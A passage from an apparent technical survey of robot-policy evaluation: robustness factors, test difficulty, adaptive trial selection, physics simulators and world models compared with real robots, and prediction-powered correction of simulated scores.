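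Morgan and colleagues compared a small policy called ACT, trained only on their benchmark's tasks, with the much larger π0.5. ACT's success rate barely changed even when the instruction was replaced with random English words, and they suspect that ACT doesn't use the instructions. The two-armed version of π0.5 succeeded 64% less often when the instruction was paraphrased and 91% less often when it was replaced with random words. Ranking the two by robustness to language would therefore put ACT first, even though it probably doesn't use the instructions.

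The "layout" factor combines two changes with different effects. For five of the ten policies, adding unfamiliar objects to the scene reduced success only slightly. Moving the target object caused a large drop, which suggests that the policies had partly memorized its position.

Most of these results come from changing one factor at a time. To see what happens with two changes together, Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each single change and each pair. Let $s_0$ be the success rate with no change, $s_A$ and $s_B$ the rates with one change, and $s_{AB}$ the rate with both. If each change removes a fixed share of successes, independently of the other, then

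$$s_{AB} = \frac{s_A\,s_B}{s_0}$$

With $s_0$ at 90% and both single changes at 60%, this predicts 40%. The actual results for pairs were consistently worse than such predictions.

Liao and colleagues found that the drops roughly added up on their real arm. This is compatible with the finding above, because adding the drops gives a lower prediction than multiplying the shares whenever both changes hurt. In the same example, two drops of 30 points leave 30%, while multiplying the shares gives 40%. The two findings aren't directly comparable, though, since Liao and colleagues scored progress rather than success. An evaluator who tests factors separately and multiplies the shares will probably be too optimistic about homes that differ in several ways. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), a benchmark with 6,300 task instances, includes both single and combined changes.

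### How difficult the conditions should be

Easy conditions are a poor way to compare policies because they take more rollouts to reveal a difference. By the sample-size formula used earlier, telling a 95% success rate from 97% takes about 1,500 rollouts per policy, while telling 40% from 60% takes about 94.

This comparison exaggerates the benefit of harder conditions, because nothing guarantees that a two-point gap will grow to 20 points. A fairer calculation keeps the difference in ability fixed and changes only the difficulty. In the logistic formula that Atreya and colleagues used, success depends on ability minus difficulty, so the ratio between the two policies' odds of success stays the same. At 95% and 97% the odds are 19 to 1 and about 32 to 1, a ratio of 1.7. Keeping that ratio gives:

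| Conditions | Weaker policy | Stronger policy | Rollouts per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 95% | 97% | 1,500 |
| Easy | 80% | 87% | 410 |
| Middling | 43% | 57% | 220 |
| Very hard | 3% | 5% | 1,500 |

Conditions of medium difficulty still reduce the testing needed by a factor of almost seven. Very hard conditions are as wasteful as very easy ones because both policies nearly always fail in them.

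Real policies don't follow the formula exactly, and which policy does better can depend on what makes the task harder. On the standard LIBERO tasks, UniVLA succeeded 95.2% of the time and a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera 95.3%. When the object layouts were changed, UniVLA fell to 34.3% and the other policy to 72.3%, a difference large enough to detect with about 23 rollouts of each. But when the starting poses were changed, UniVLA did better, with 50.3% against 43.7%. Choosing conditions only because they separate the policies may therefore unintentionally determine which policy scores higher.

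In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota team explains that it designed its tasks to be quite difficult. It aimed for success rates around 50%, though many ended up well above or below that. For a similar reason, it left out shifts that made most attempts fail, because they would have shown little about which policy was better.

Partial credit helps when a task turns out too hard. The team tested policies on five complicated real tasks, such as slicing an apple. Success rates distinguished the policies on only two of the tasks, while counts of completed steps distinguished them on four. One policy never finished setting a breakfast table, for example, but the team could still compare its partial progress with that of the other policies.

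Tuning the difficulty means that the success rate no longer predicts how the robot would perform outside the test. A 50% success rate on these tasks, for example, doesn't mean that the robot would fail half the time in a kitchen. The Toyota team acknowledges that it could raise or lower the absolute rates by widening the range of starting states or changing the number of demonstrations, and it treats the relative rates as its main result.

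Even comparing drops in success rate can mislead when the ordinary success rate is already low. The two-armed π0.5 succeeded in only 12.6% of ordinary rollouts in Morgan and colleagues' benchmark, so its average success rate couldn't fall by more than 12.6 points under any change. The benchmark's averages exclude tasks with an ordinary success rate below 10%, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

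### Three kinds of test set

Estimating a success rate, comparing policies and finding failures call for different conditions, as explained earlier. Each kind of test set also invites its own misreading:

| Test set | How to choose conditions | Question it answers | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Representative** | At random, as often as they occur in use | How often will the policy succeed? | "No failures found" means there are no weaknesses |
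| **Discriminating** | Where the candidates succeed about half the time | Which policy is better under these conditions? | "50% success" is a forecast |
| **Failure-seeking** | Where the policy seems likely to break | What makes it fail? | "80% failures" is the failure rate in use |

A failure-seeking test that finds no failures is also easy to over-interpret. It shows that the tester guessed wrong about where the policy would fail, but the policy may still have weaknesses that nobody thought of.

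An evaluator can sometimes turn a test with deliberately chosen conditions into a forecast by reweighting the results. In the wine-glass example, a test with glasses on half the tables would give a success rate of 67.5%. Four home tables in ten have glasses, and weighting the results accordingly gives the right forecast, $0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 40\% = 73\%$. Reweighting requires that the evaluator knows how often each condition occurs and has tested every condition that matters, and that the tested tables with glasses resemble those in homes.

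The overall score on a factor benchmark depends on how its designers weighted the factors. According to *DIVA* (2026), LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 variants, including 1,599 with changed cameras and 1,550 with changed starting poses, and runs each variant once. OpenVLA-OFT's overall success rate is 69.6%, but it rises to 81% if we leave out those two factors. The second figure is more relevant to a robot whose camera and starting pose never change, though neither predicts the success rate in a particular kitchen.

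Developers who know where a policy fails still have to work out what training data to collect. Liao and colleagues collected extra demonstrations either in conditions where they had seen the policy fail or in those where a statistical model predicted it would do worst. The observed failures were milder on average, but demonstrations collected there improved the policy more. In a cup-righting task, they raised the average score by 0.61 on a three-point scale, compared with 0.45 for demonstrations at the predicted failures.

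### Measuring distance from the training data

Conditions far from the training data seem the most likely to cause failures, so it would be useful to identify them in advance. How far a condition is from the data depends on the policy's training as well as on the condition, and broader training doesn't help equally with every factor. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional, more varied demonstrations, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting poses.

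Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, connect distance to performance with a theorem. They studied teams of simulated agents, such as robots that fetch shelves in a warehouse, trained on recorded data from several tasks and tested on others. Let $d(z, z')$ measure how much two tasks differ in their rewards and in what each action leads to. Assume that no policy's score changes by more than $L\,d(z,z')$ between two tasks, and that the trained policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score on every training task. On a new task, its shortfall from the best policy is then at most

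$$\varepsilon + 2L \min_{i} d(z_i, z_{\text{test}})$$

where $z_i$ runs over the training tasks. The argument compares the new task with its nearest training task. Moving between them can change the trained policy's score by at most $L\,d$, and the best policy's score by the same amount, which explains the factor of two. On the training task itself, the shortfall is at most $\varepsilon$.

Nobody can calculate $d$ directly for these tasks, so Hidaoui and colleagues describe each task with a few hand-picked numbers, such as how many agents and shelves it has. They define a test task's *proxy coverage* as one minus its distance, measured with these numbers, from the nearest training task. As they added training tasks, coverage rose and performance on unseen tasks generally improved. Adding recorded data from the same tasks helped much less.

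This is only weak evidence that coverage predicts performance. Adding a task can never increase the distance to the nearest one, so coverage would rise or stay level whatever the policy did. The comparison between environments doesn't support the link either. Coverage rose steeply in a foraging game, but training on several tasks improved test scores there by a factor of only 1.3. In a game about connecting points on a grid, coverage levelled off early, but scores improved by a factor of 2.9. These factors also depend on how badly the agents did after training on a single task. A more convincing test would be to predict scores on individual new tasks from their distances and then check the predictions.

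For the table-clearing arm, the evaluator would also have to decide how many centimetres of table height count as much as a given change in brightness. The theorem doesn't determine this conversion, but some adaptive methods learn it from the test results.

### Letting earlier results choose the next trial

If the arm clears a table at 70 cm and another at 74 cm, it will probably clear one at 72 cm, so that rollout would teach the evaluator little. Adaptive selection uses a statistical model of the policy's performance to find trials that would teach more. The version that Liao and colleagues studied works like this:

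1. The evaluator lists the factors and their values. Liao and colleagues used an 11-by-11 grid of object positions, three table heights and three camera positions. After excluding positions that the arm couldn't reach or where objects would overlap, this left between 723 and 804 conditions per task.
2. The evaluator runs 30 trials in randomly chosen conditions and scores the policy's progress in each.
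3. A statistical model fitted to these scores predicts the score in every untested condition, along with how uncertain each prediction is.
4. A selection rule picks the condition where a trial should be most informative.
5. The evaluator runs that trial, adds the score to the data and refits the model. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out, in this case after 100 trials.

One of the models, a *Gaussian process*, assumes that similar conditions have similar scores. Before any trials, it gives the scores in conditions $x$ and $x'$ the covariance

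$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i - x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the score in any one condition, and $\ell_i$ is the *length scale* of factor $i$, which the program estimates from the results. If performance changes quickly with table height, the estimated length scale for height is short, so even heights that differ by only a few centimetres count as far apart.

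If the results for two conditions have a correlation of 0.9, measuring one exactly reduces the variance of the prediction for the other by 81% (the square of the correlation). At a correlation of 0.3, the reduction is only 9%. The simplest selection rule is to next test the condition with the highest remaining variance, which tends to be far from those already tested.

Conditions with high uncertainty aren't always worth testing, however. For example, four networks fitted to the same data might each predict the chance of success in some condition. If all four predict 50%, they agree that the outcome is down to chance, and a trial won't help to choose between them. If two predict 95% and two predict 5%, the average is still 50%, but one trial will give strong evidence against one pair. The *BALD* rule (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) measures this difference as the entropy of the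 average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It gives 0 bits in the first case and 0.71 in the second.

Liao and colleagues ran all 2,331 conditions on a real arm, across three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They then tested the adaptive method on the recorded scores. It typically matched the best prediction accuracy of random selection with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100. On a measure that also rewards realistic uncertainty, it saved 50 to 65 trials.

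These savings may be somewhat overstated. The recommended combination, four networks with BALD, did best on the same three tasks used to choose it. Random selection was tested with a Gaussian process instead, so part of the combination's advantage might come from the networks rather than the choice of trials. Random selection was still a strong baseline, and not every adaptive variant beat it.

An adaptive test may also save trials without saving time. An evaluator who picks 100 conditions at random can sort them by table height and camera position before starting, so that covering nine set-ups takes only eight changes. An adaptive tester can't sort the conditions in advance, because each choice depends on the previous result. Suppose the adaptive test needs 70 trials of one minute each, and after the first 30 it moves between the nine set-ups as if at random. It will then change set-up about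 36 more times than the random test. If each change takes longer than about 50 seconds, the adaptive test will take longer overall, despite saving 30 minutes on trials.

Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, include this cost in the selection rule. They consider several policies and many tasks, and score each possible trial as

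$$\frac{\text{expected information}}{\lambda \times \text{cost of switching to that task} + 1}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the cost matters. With $\lambda = 1$, a trial on the current task worth 0.3 bits scores 0.3. A trial worth 0.7 bits on another task, with a switching cost of 3, scores only 0.175, so the evaluator stays put. The rule considers one step at a time. It puts the whole cost of a switch on the first trial, even if ten informative trials would follow at the new task, and Anwar and colleagues suggest planning several trials ahead.

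Their model predicts results on one task from results on tasks with similar descriptions, giving extra weight to the verb. Success at picking up an apple therefore raises the predicted success at picking up an orange. This worked better than treating the tasks as unrelated.

In tests on existing results from real robots and a simulator, adaptive selection estimated each policy's average score on each task better than random selection, often at lower cost. It was only slightly, and not consistently, better at predicting the full spread of outcomes. On the two sets of real-robot results, choosing a task and running every policy on it generally cost less than choosing a policy and a task separately each time.

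### Abrupt changes and missing factors

All these methods assume that performance varies smoothly, so that a result in one condition helps predict results in similar conditions. Hidaoui and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold when tasks differ by abrupt changes in structure. An obvious example is a table placed one centimetre beyond the arm's reach. Less obviously, Vincent and colleagues' ice-pouring robot usually coped with other objects on the table but almost always failed when one of them was red. A model that described clutter only by the number of objects would have averaged the results with and without a red object.

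For Liao and colleagues' three factors, the assumption seems to have worked reasonably well. After 100 trials, the model accurately predicted the average effect of unfamiliar object positions, table heights and camera positions, but its errors on individual conditions never fell to zero. Liao and colleagues ran each condition only once because the policy had behaved consistently when they repeated conditions, so it is unclear from the data how much of the remaining error comes from chance and how much from abrupt changes between neighbouring conditions. Repeating some conditions would help separate the two. If neighbouring conditions differ by much more than repeats of the same condition, the grid is too coarse.

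An adaptive method can also miss an abrupt change because it avoids conditions where its predictions have low uncertainty. Choosing some trials at random helps catch such changes, and Anwar and colleagues do this for a tenth of their selections. Random trials also help with forecasting, because the raw success rate over adaptively chosen conditions isn't an estimate of $\mu^*$.

A factor that isn't on the list won't be tested, whichever selection method is used. Liao and colleagues kept the lighting, the orientation of the objects and the arm's starting pose the same throughout, so their results don't show the effect of the starting pose, which was one of the two most damaging factors in LIBERO-Plus. Testing just three starting poses would have tripled the number of conditions.

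The evaluator can look for missing factors by comparing the model's forecast with results from randomly chosen homes. Suppose that, given the heights, lighting and clutter recorded in 50 homes, the model predicts the arm will clear 80% of tables, but one rollout in each home produces only 27 successes. The Wilson interval for the true rate is 40% to 67%, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Either the model is wrong about the listed factors, or the homes differ from the laboratory in some way that nobody recorded. Watching the 23 failures is probably the quickest way to find out which.

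## Simulators and learned world models as substitutes

An evaluator can test far more conditions in simulation than on a real arm because nobody has to set up physical objects. The results are only useful if they resemble what the real robot would do. A physics simulator relies on equations written by engineers, while a world model relies on patterns learned from video, so they make different kinds of errors.

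### Copying a real scene into a physics simulator

A physics simulator needs a description of everything that affects the robot, including shapes, weights, friction, lights and cameras. Badithela and colleagues tested a real arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and copied the scene like this:

1. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and scaled it to the object's real size.
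2. They lined up the simulated arm with the real one by hand and copied the calibration of both cameras.
3. They put the real table's texture on a simulated table and added a 3D scan of the background.
4. They adjusted the lighting until the policy did as well as possible in simulation.

The last step tunes the simulator using the policy's own results, which could make the simulated scores too high, but they were slightly lower than the real ones.

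The simulated arm also has to move like the real one. A motor takes time to reach a commanded position, and two numbers called gains set how hard a simulated joint pulls towards that position and how strongly it damps the movement. The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from X Square Robot, describes how to tune them. The team recorded a two-armed robot while a person steered it, sent the same commands to the simulated robot, and compared the positions and angles of the grippers frame by frame. A search program then looked for gains that kept the typical error small, with an extra penalty for occasional large errors. The team reports that the simulated robot stayed within millimetres of the real one. It also warns that the best gains for following a path may not be the best for tasks with a lot of contact, where friction, impacts and soft objects also matter.

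SIMPLER (2024) was an early project to compare this kind of copy with real robots. According to Badithela and colleagues, it adjusted both the robot's motion and the look of the images, and it ranked policies in the same order as the real trials did. PolaRiS (2025) reconstructs a real scene by Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. *SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) notes that each new scene needs its own reconstruction. Simulating the table-clearing arm in 232 homes would therefore require someone to visit and scan each home.

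### Measuring agreement

Suppose an evaluator has tested $N$ policies both in reality and in simulation, with real success rates $R_i$ and simulated rates $S_i$. The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(S_i - \bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2\,\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}}$$

Rank correlation, in its commonest form (Spearman's), is the same calculation applied to the policies' places in the order instead of their success rates. *Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which became a standard measure with SIMPLER, takes into account how serious each mistake in the order is:

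$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\text{simulation orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the simulated order is wrong and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest real gap among its wrongly ordered pairs, then averages these gaps over all policies. The 1.5-point figure for AutoEval's automatic tests was an MMRV.

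The measures can disagree. Here are three invented sets of simulated results for policies with real success rates of 30%, 60% and 65%:

| Simulated success rates | Pearson | Rank correlation | MMRV (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 45% | 0.96 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 50%, 20%, 70% | 0.02 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 50%, 80%, 85% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The simulator in the first row ranks two almost equally good policies in the wrong order, which hardly matters. The one in the second row ranks a policy that succeeds 30% of the time above one that succeeds 60% of the time, yet its rank correlation is the same. In the third row, every score is 20 points too high. A constant error like this doesn't change rank correlation, Pearson correlation or MMRV, although Tseng and colleagues describe Pearson correlation as a measure of absolute calibration. For forecasting a success rate, the average absolute difference between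 simulated and real rates is more useful.

### One policy, simulated and real

X2Real checked its simulator on eight tasks in a copy of a real green-screen booth, using a single policy trained only on real data. Across tasks, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.84 for progress scores and 0.74 for success rates. These estimates are imprecise because there were only eight tasks, and an approximate 95% interval for the 0.84 runs from 0.33 to 0.97. The result suggests that tasks that are hard for the real robot also tend to be hard in simulation. It can't show whether the simulator ranks policies correctly, because X2Real tested only one.

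Simulation agreed with reality much better on five general tasks (0.96 for success rates) than on three that needed precision. The policy succeeded in putting a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf 70% of the time in reality but never in simulation. The simulated robot would misplace the glasses, and their legs would sometimes fold, which left the policy in a situation that had never occurred in its training.

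Behaviour can also differ between simulation and reality when success rates are similar. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in all the real rollouts and 80% of the simulated ones. The real robot succeeded on the first try, but the simulated robot took about ten tries in the rollout the team analysed. Repeated attempts were also common in the other simulated rollouts. A stricter time limit would probably have produced a large gap between the two success rates.

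X2Real also has a harder set of simulated tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and layouts, on which the best of four policies fell from 53.9% to 34.3%. The comparison with real trials covered only the booth, so it's unclear how well this drop predicts a real robot's performance in new surroundings.

A simulator can also pause while a policy computes its next action. The team let GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, control the robot in the harder tests, and it succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as the best specialised policy. But each decision took more than 30 seconds, and the simulation was paused during that time, whereas objects around a real robot could have kept moving. The team says that these results don't describe real-time control.

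### Generating the next camera image

A world model doesn't need 3D models or friction values. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, run a policy inside one as follows:

1. The world model receives real images of the starting scene from the robot's three cameras.
2. The policy looks at the images and chooses an action.
3. The world model starts with random noise in place of the next images and removes the noise in four steps. The earlier images and the chosen action guide the result.
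4. The policy receives the generated images as if they came from cameras, and chooses its next action. The cycle continues for 30 seconds of robot time.
5. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, watches the video and scores the policy's progress from 0 to 5.

The evaluator would only need starting images from another home to try the table-clearing arm there. But the world model soon works entirely from its own output, so its errors can build on each other. If a glass comes out slightly misshapen in one image, the next image starts from the misshapen glass. Jeon and colleagues reduce this problem by including the model's own imperfect images in its training.

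Tseng and colleagues added a check that runs alongside the world model. Their network can also estimate the movement shown in the generated images. If this differs too much from the movement the policy output, the evaluator stops the rollout before the errors get worse. Without this check, the correlation with real results fell from 0.929 to 0.871.

The camera views must also be consistent with one another, because a glass that is upright in one view and toppled in another would give the policy contradictory input. According to Tseng and colleagues, Google DeepMind's evaluator for its Gemini Robotics policies, which builds on the video generator Veo, joins the views together and relies on the network's attention to keep them consistent. Tseng and colleagues explicitly train their own model for consistency by giving it one view and having it generate the others.

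### World models compared with real robots

Jeon and colleagues repeated RoboArena's real-robot comparisons inside their world model. They ran eight policies from the starting images of the real sessions, for 4,186 rollouts in total. The Pearson correlation with the real leaderboard was 0.989 and the rank correlation was 0.970. The test took 100 hours on H100 graphics processors, or about a minute and a half per rollout. At four minutes each, the same number of real rollouts would take about 280 hours.

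This is fairly strong evidence that a world model can rank policies, because the reference results came from real robots and the test went beyond the world model's training environments, although the type of robot was familiar. Without partial credit, when the judge marked each video only as a success or a failure, the rank correlation dropped to 0.922. This may be partly because a world model sometimes makes an object vanish halfway through a task, and partial credit lets the policy keep the points it had earned by then.

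The paper's test in extreme environments is much weaker evidence. Jeon and colleagues used an image editor to turn 175 of the starting images into scenes such as mine tunnels, spacecraft and disaster sites, then ran the policies in those scenes. The results had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard, and they suggest that the method could therefore evaluate policies before deployment in such places. But the correlation shows only that the policies kept roughly the same order in the edited scenes, and nobody tested the robots in real environments of this kind. If a policy does fail in the dark, an accurate evaluation should differ from the ordinary leaderboard.

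Tseng and colleagues tested a job much like the table-clearing arm's, in which a robot sorts utensils into one bin and rubbish into another. They compared the world model's results for seven checkpoints with real trials, using 36 or 37 matching starting states for each checkpoint. Four checkpoints did the job that the world model had seen in training, and three did the same job with the bins swapped. The swapped job was a new task, but it used the same table and the same kinds of object, so it did not test a new kitchen.

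The correlation of 0.929 is calculated from 21 points, because each of the seven policy checkpoints has separate success rates for following the instruction, lifting objects and placing them. Placing is harder than following instructions for every checkpoint. An evaluator that gave all seven the same three scores, equal to the real average for each criterion, would reach a correlation of 0.76 without distinguishing between any of the checkpoints. The 0.929 is clearly better, but it should be compared with 0.76 rather than zero.

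The results also differ between the two jobs. On the familiar job, the correlation was 0.984 and the MMRV about 2 points. On the reversed job, they were 0.870 and 17 points, although three checkpoints are too few for a precise estimate. When Tseng and colleagues fed the world model the actions recorded in the real trials, the correlation was about 0.96 on both jobs. The extra error on the reversed job therefore appeared when the policy chose its own actions inside the world model. Replaying recorded actions avoids this error but requires the real trials that the world model was meant to replace.

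Building a world model also takes data and compute. This one needed 381 hours of robot recordings, as much time as 5,700 four-minute rollouts, and about two days of training on 32 processors. It takes 2.3 seconds to generate 1.6 seconds of movement, which is slower than the robot, but many copies can run at once and none needs a person to reset the table. Building one makes sense for a developer who already has the recordings and tests new checkpoints every week.

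### Success where the real attempt failed

Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, in which the object nearly always rises with the gripper after it closes. A world model can learn this pattern without learning that the fingers have to touch the object. It may then show a glass rising with the gripper after a missed grasp, and the test would wrongly count the policy's attempt as a success.

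Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *DreamTrue* without recording more robot failures. They altered recorded movements so that the gripper ended up somewhere else, then had the world model generate video of the result. There is no real video of these altered attempts for comparison, but a person can still spot errors such as a floating cup. The team collected human judgements on 44,900 generated videos, trained a second network to predict them, and used its predictions as a reward to train the world model further. On 160 altered movements, the share of videos with an implausible interaction between robot and object fell from 48% to 6%.

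They then measured the effect on success rates. Four policies supplied 240 sequences of actions for three tasks at two levels of difficulty, for 24 combinations in all. People watched the generated videos and judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The improved model's average error in the success rate was 7.08 percentage points, compared with 12.92 for a baseline world model. This is equivalent to about 17 wrong outcomes out of 240 instead of 31, after opposite errors within each combination cancel out. A straight line fitted to the baseline's results gives a policy that never succeeds a score of almost 9%, while the improved model's line gives it a score close to zero.

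This comparison checked the world model against another simulator, RoboTwin 2.0, rather than a real robot. The world model had also trained on recordings from RoboTwin, so the test doesn't show how large the error would be in an unfamiliar place. It was given fixed sequences of actions, so the policies couldn't react to its mistakes. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their reward scores only what is visible. If a wine glass might either slip or hold, videos of both outcomes look plausible, and the reward doesn't show which would really happen.

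Realistic images are therefore poor evidence of an accurate evaluator. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company GigaAI, compared generated rollouts with real ones and graded outcome and appearance together, so that a convincing video with the wrong outcome scored lower than a distorted one with the right outcome. The study used 324,000 generated segments, with 20 to 30 in each complete rollout, so it probably covered between 11,000 and 16,000 complete rollouts. It found that following the robot's actions accurately over a long rollout mattered more than short-term visual realism.

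In X2Real's simulator, the error with the glasses went the other way, and a fairly capable policy scored zero. Simulated success rates can be too high or too low, so an evaluator has to check the direction of the error for each simulator and task.

### Policies that reach new states

A simulator may agree with reality on every policy that anyone has checked and still be wrong about the next one. Suppose it is exact as long as a rollout stays among states that it models well, and could show anything at all outside them. Let $q$ be the share of a policy's rollouts that leave those states. The remaining rollouts end the same way in simulation and in reality, so

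$$|R - S| \le q$$

If the arm's older checkpoints all lift plates in much the same way and leave the well-modelled states in 3% of rollouts, their simulated success rates are within 3 points of the real ones, and the correlation between the two will probably look excellent. But if a new policy slides plates to the edge of the table before gripping them, the simulator's friction is wrong, and 40% of the policy's rollouts depend on that friction, its simulated success rate could be wrong by up to 40 points. The older checkpoints' results would not reveal this error because none of them slid plates.

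Choosing policies by their simulated scores makes the problem worse. The highest-scoring checkpoint is more likely than the others to have benefited from an error, which is also why the best observed success rate among many checkpoints overstates the true rate. Running more rollouts reduces chance errors but not errors in the simulator. If simulated objects stick to a gripper that narrowly misses them, a policy with sloppy grasps can score highest, and training in the simulator would encourage such grasps. A developer can limit the damage by running new real trials whenever a policy behaves differently from those already checked.

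### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, corrects for simulator error. It uses *prediction-powered inference*, which combines a few reliable measurements with many easily obtained predictions. Suppose the simulated arm clears 70% of tables in copies of 1,000 homes. The evaluator also tests both the simulated arm and the real one in 50 other homes, where the simulated arm clears 72% of tables and the real arm clears 60%. The simulator overestimates success in those homes by 12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is $70\% - 12\% = 58\%$.

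Let $Y_i$ be the real score in home $i$, $f_i$ the simulated score in the copy of that home, $n$ the number of homes with both, and $N$ the number with only a simulated score. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N} f_j$$

If both sets of homes are random draws from the same distribution, the first term has expected value $\mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[f]$ and the second has expected value $\mathbb{E}[f]$. These add up to $\mathbb{E}[Y]$, the real success rate $\mu^*$, no matter how biased the simulator is.

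A bad simulator makes the estimate noisier instead. Let $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ be the variances of the real and simulated scores, and $\rho$ their correlation across homes. The two sets of homes are independent, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}$$

With equal variances $\sigma^2$, this becomes

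$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \sigma^2\left[\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n} + \frac{1}{N}\right]$$

The $n$ real trials alone would give $\sigma^2/n$. Adding the simulator can only help if $2(1-\rho)$ is below 1, so the correlation must exceed 0.5. For a correlation of 0.7, with 50 real and 1,000 further simulated trials, the bracket is $0.6/50 + 1/1{,}000 = 0.013$. Real trials alone would need $1/0.013$, or about 77, to do as well. Other correlations give:

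| Correlation across trials | 50 real trials are worth, with 1,000 simulated | With unlimited simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 77 | 83 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 250 |

Running more than a thousand simulated trials adds little, because the extra trials don't reduce the uncertainty in the correction. If simulated and real results are uncorrelated, using the simulator makes the real trials half as informative.

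The evaluator can reduce this problem by giving the simulated scores less weight. If the weight roughly equals the correlation, any positive correlation helps, and at a correlation of 0.7 the 50 real trials are as informative as about 94 real trials without simulation. But the evaluator then has to estimate the correlation from the same few real trials. Badithela and colleagues tested a method of this type on artificial data, and in some cases its intervals contained the true value less often than they should, particularly as the number of simulated trials grew. SureSim gives the simulated scores full weight, and its intervals have guaranteed coverage even for small samples.

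They tried it on two policies with the toy kitchen items. One was a diffusion policy that had learned to pick up only a tomato. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy fine-tuned on seven objects, which they tested from two sets of starting positions. Each test used 60 paired real and simulated scores:

| Test | Correlation across trials | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
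|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The variances alone suggest savings of more than 40% in the first test and about a third in the second. The actual savings are smaller, probably because an interval that is guaranteed to hold for small samples must allow for the whole range of possible corrections, which is wider than the range of scores.

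In the failing case, the simulator's average score for π0 was close to the real one (0.93 versus 0.98). But π0 succeeded almost everywhere, and its rare real failures were unrelated to its rare simulated ones. The differences between real and simulated scores therefore varied about twice as much as the real scores did. Including the fourth starting position, which was harder in both reality and simulation, raised the correlation to 0.59.

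Chance also limits the correlation between simulated and real results. In the earlier example, the arm succeeded 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 25 points between homes. Even a simulator that predicted the exact success rate in every home couldn't predict whether a particular rollout would succeed. Its predictions would reduce the variance of a rollout's result only from 0.24 to 0.1775, so 50 real rollouts would give an estimate as precise as at most 68 without the simulator. If the simulator ran only once per home, chance would affect its result too, and the correlation with a single real rollout would be 0.26. Badithela and colleagues reduced the noise in the simulated results by averaging 20 runs from slightly different positions around each real starting point.

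The guarantee also requires the extra simulated trials to come from the same distribution as the real ones. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the team took the extra objects from a simulation library, leaving out types with no counterpart among the toy items. In the four-position test, π0's average simulated score was 0.820 on copies of the real items and 0.772 on the library objects. The formula above then gives 0.777, almost five points below the real average of 0.825. Some of this gap may be chance. But if the library objects are harder to pick up, the corrected estimate is too low for the toy items, and adding more library objects won't correct it.

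Building the simulator takes work that may outweigh the savings. In the π0 test, the 20% saving is 12 to 15 real rollouts, or about an hour at four minutes each. That wouldn't justify modelling 120 objects for one such test, but a developer who tests dozens of policies on the same objects could save far more.

### Correlation across policies and across trials

The correlation in these formulas measures how well a single policy's simulated score in a particular home predicts its real score in that home. The 0.989 in *RoboWorld* instead measures whether policies with higher average scores in the world model also rank higher in reality. Putting 0.989 into the formula would suggest that 50 real trials are as informative as almost 700, but the leaderboard comparison does not support that conclusion.

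The correlation between simulated and real success can be perfect across policies and zero across the rollouts of each policy. If eight policies had real success rates from 10% to 80%, and a simulator decided each rollout by a random draw at the policy's real rate, it would rank the policies perfectly given enough rollouts, but its results would contain no information about which homes are difficult. Conversely, a simulator could predict very well which tables each policy fails on and still rank two policies wrongly, for example if it gave one of them a few extra successes everywhere. X2Real's 0.84 is a correlation across tasks for one policy, so it doesn't show how well the simulator ranks policies or predicts individual rollouts.

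A developer who only wants to choose a checkpoint needs simulated and real results to agree across policies, and can test this by running several checkpoints in both settings. For SureSim, the evaluator can run a pilot with the policy being tested and check whether the differences between paired real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. Badithela and colleagues consider this a necessary condition for putting much effort into large-scale simulation. They also see world models as an appealing replacement for physics simulators because a few images are enough to set up a new scene, but evaluators would first need to measure how well paired real and generated trials agree.

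## Scores computed without running the policy

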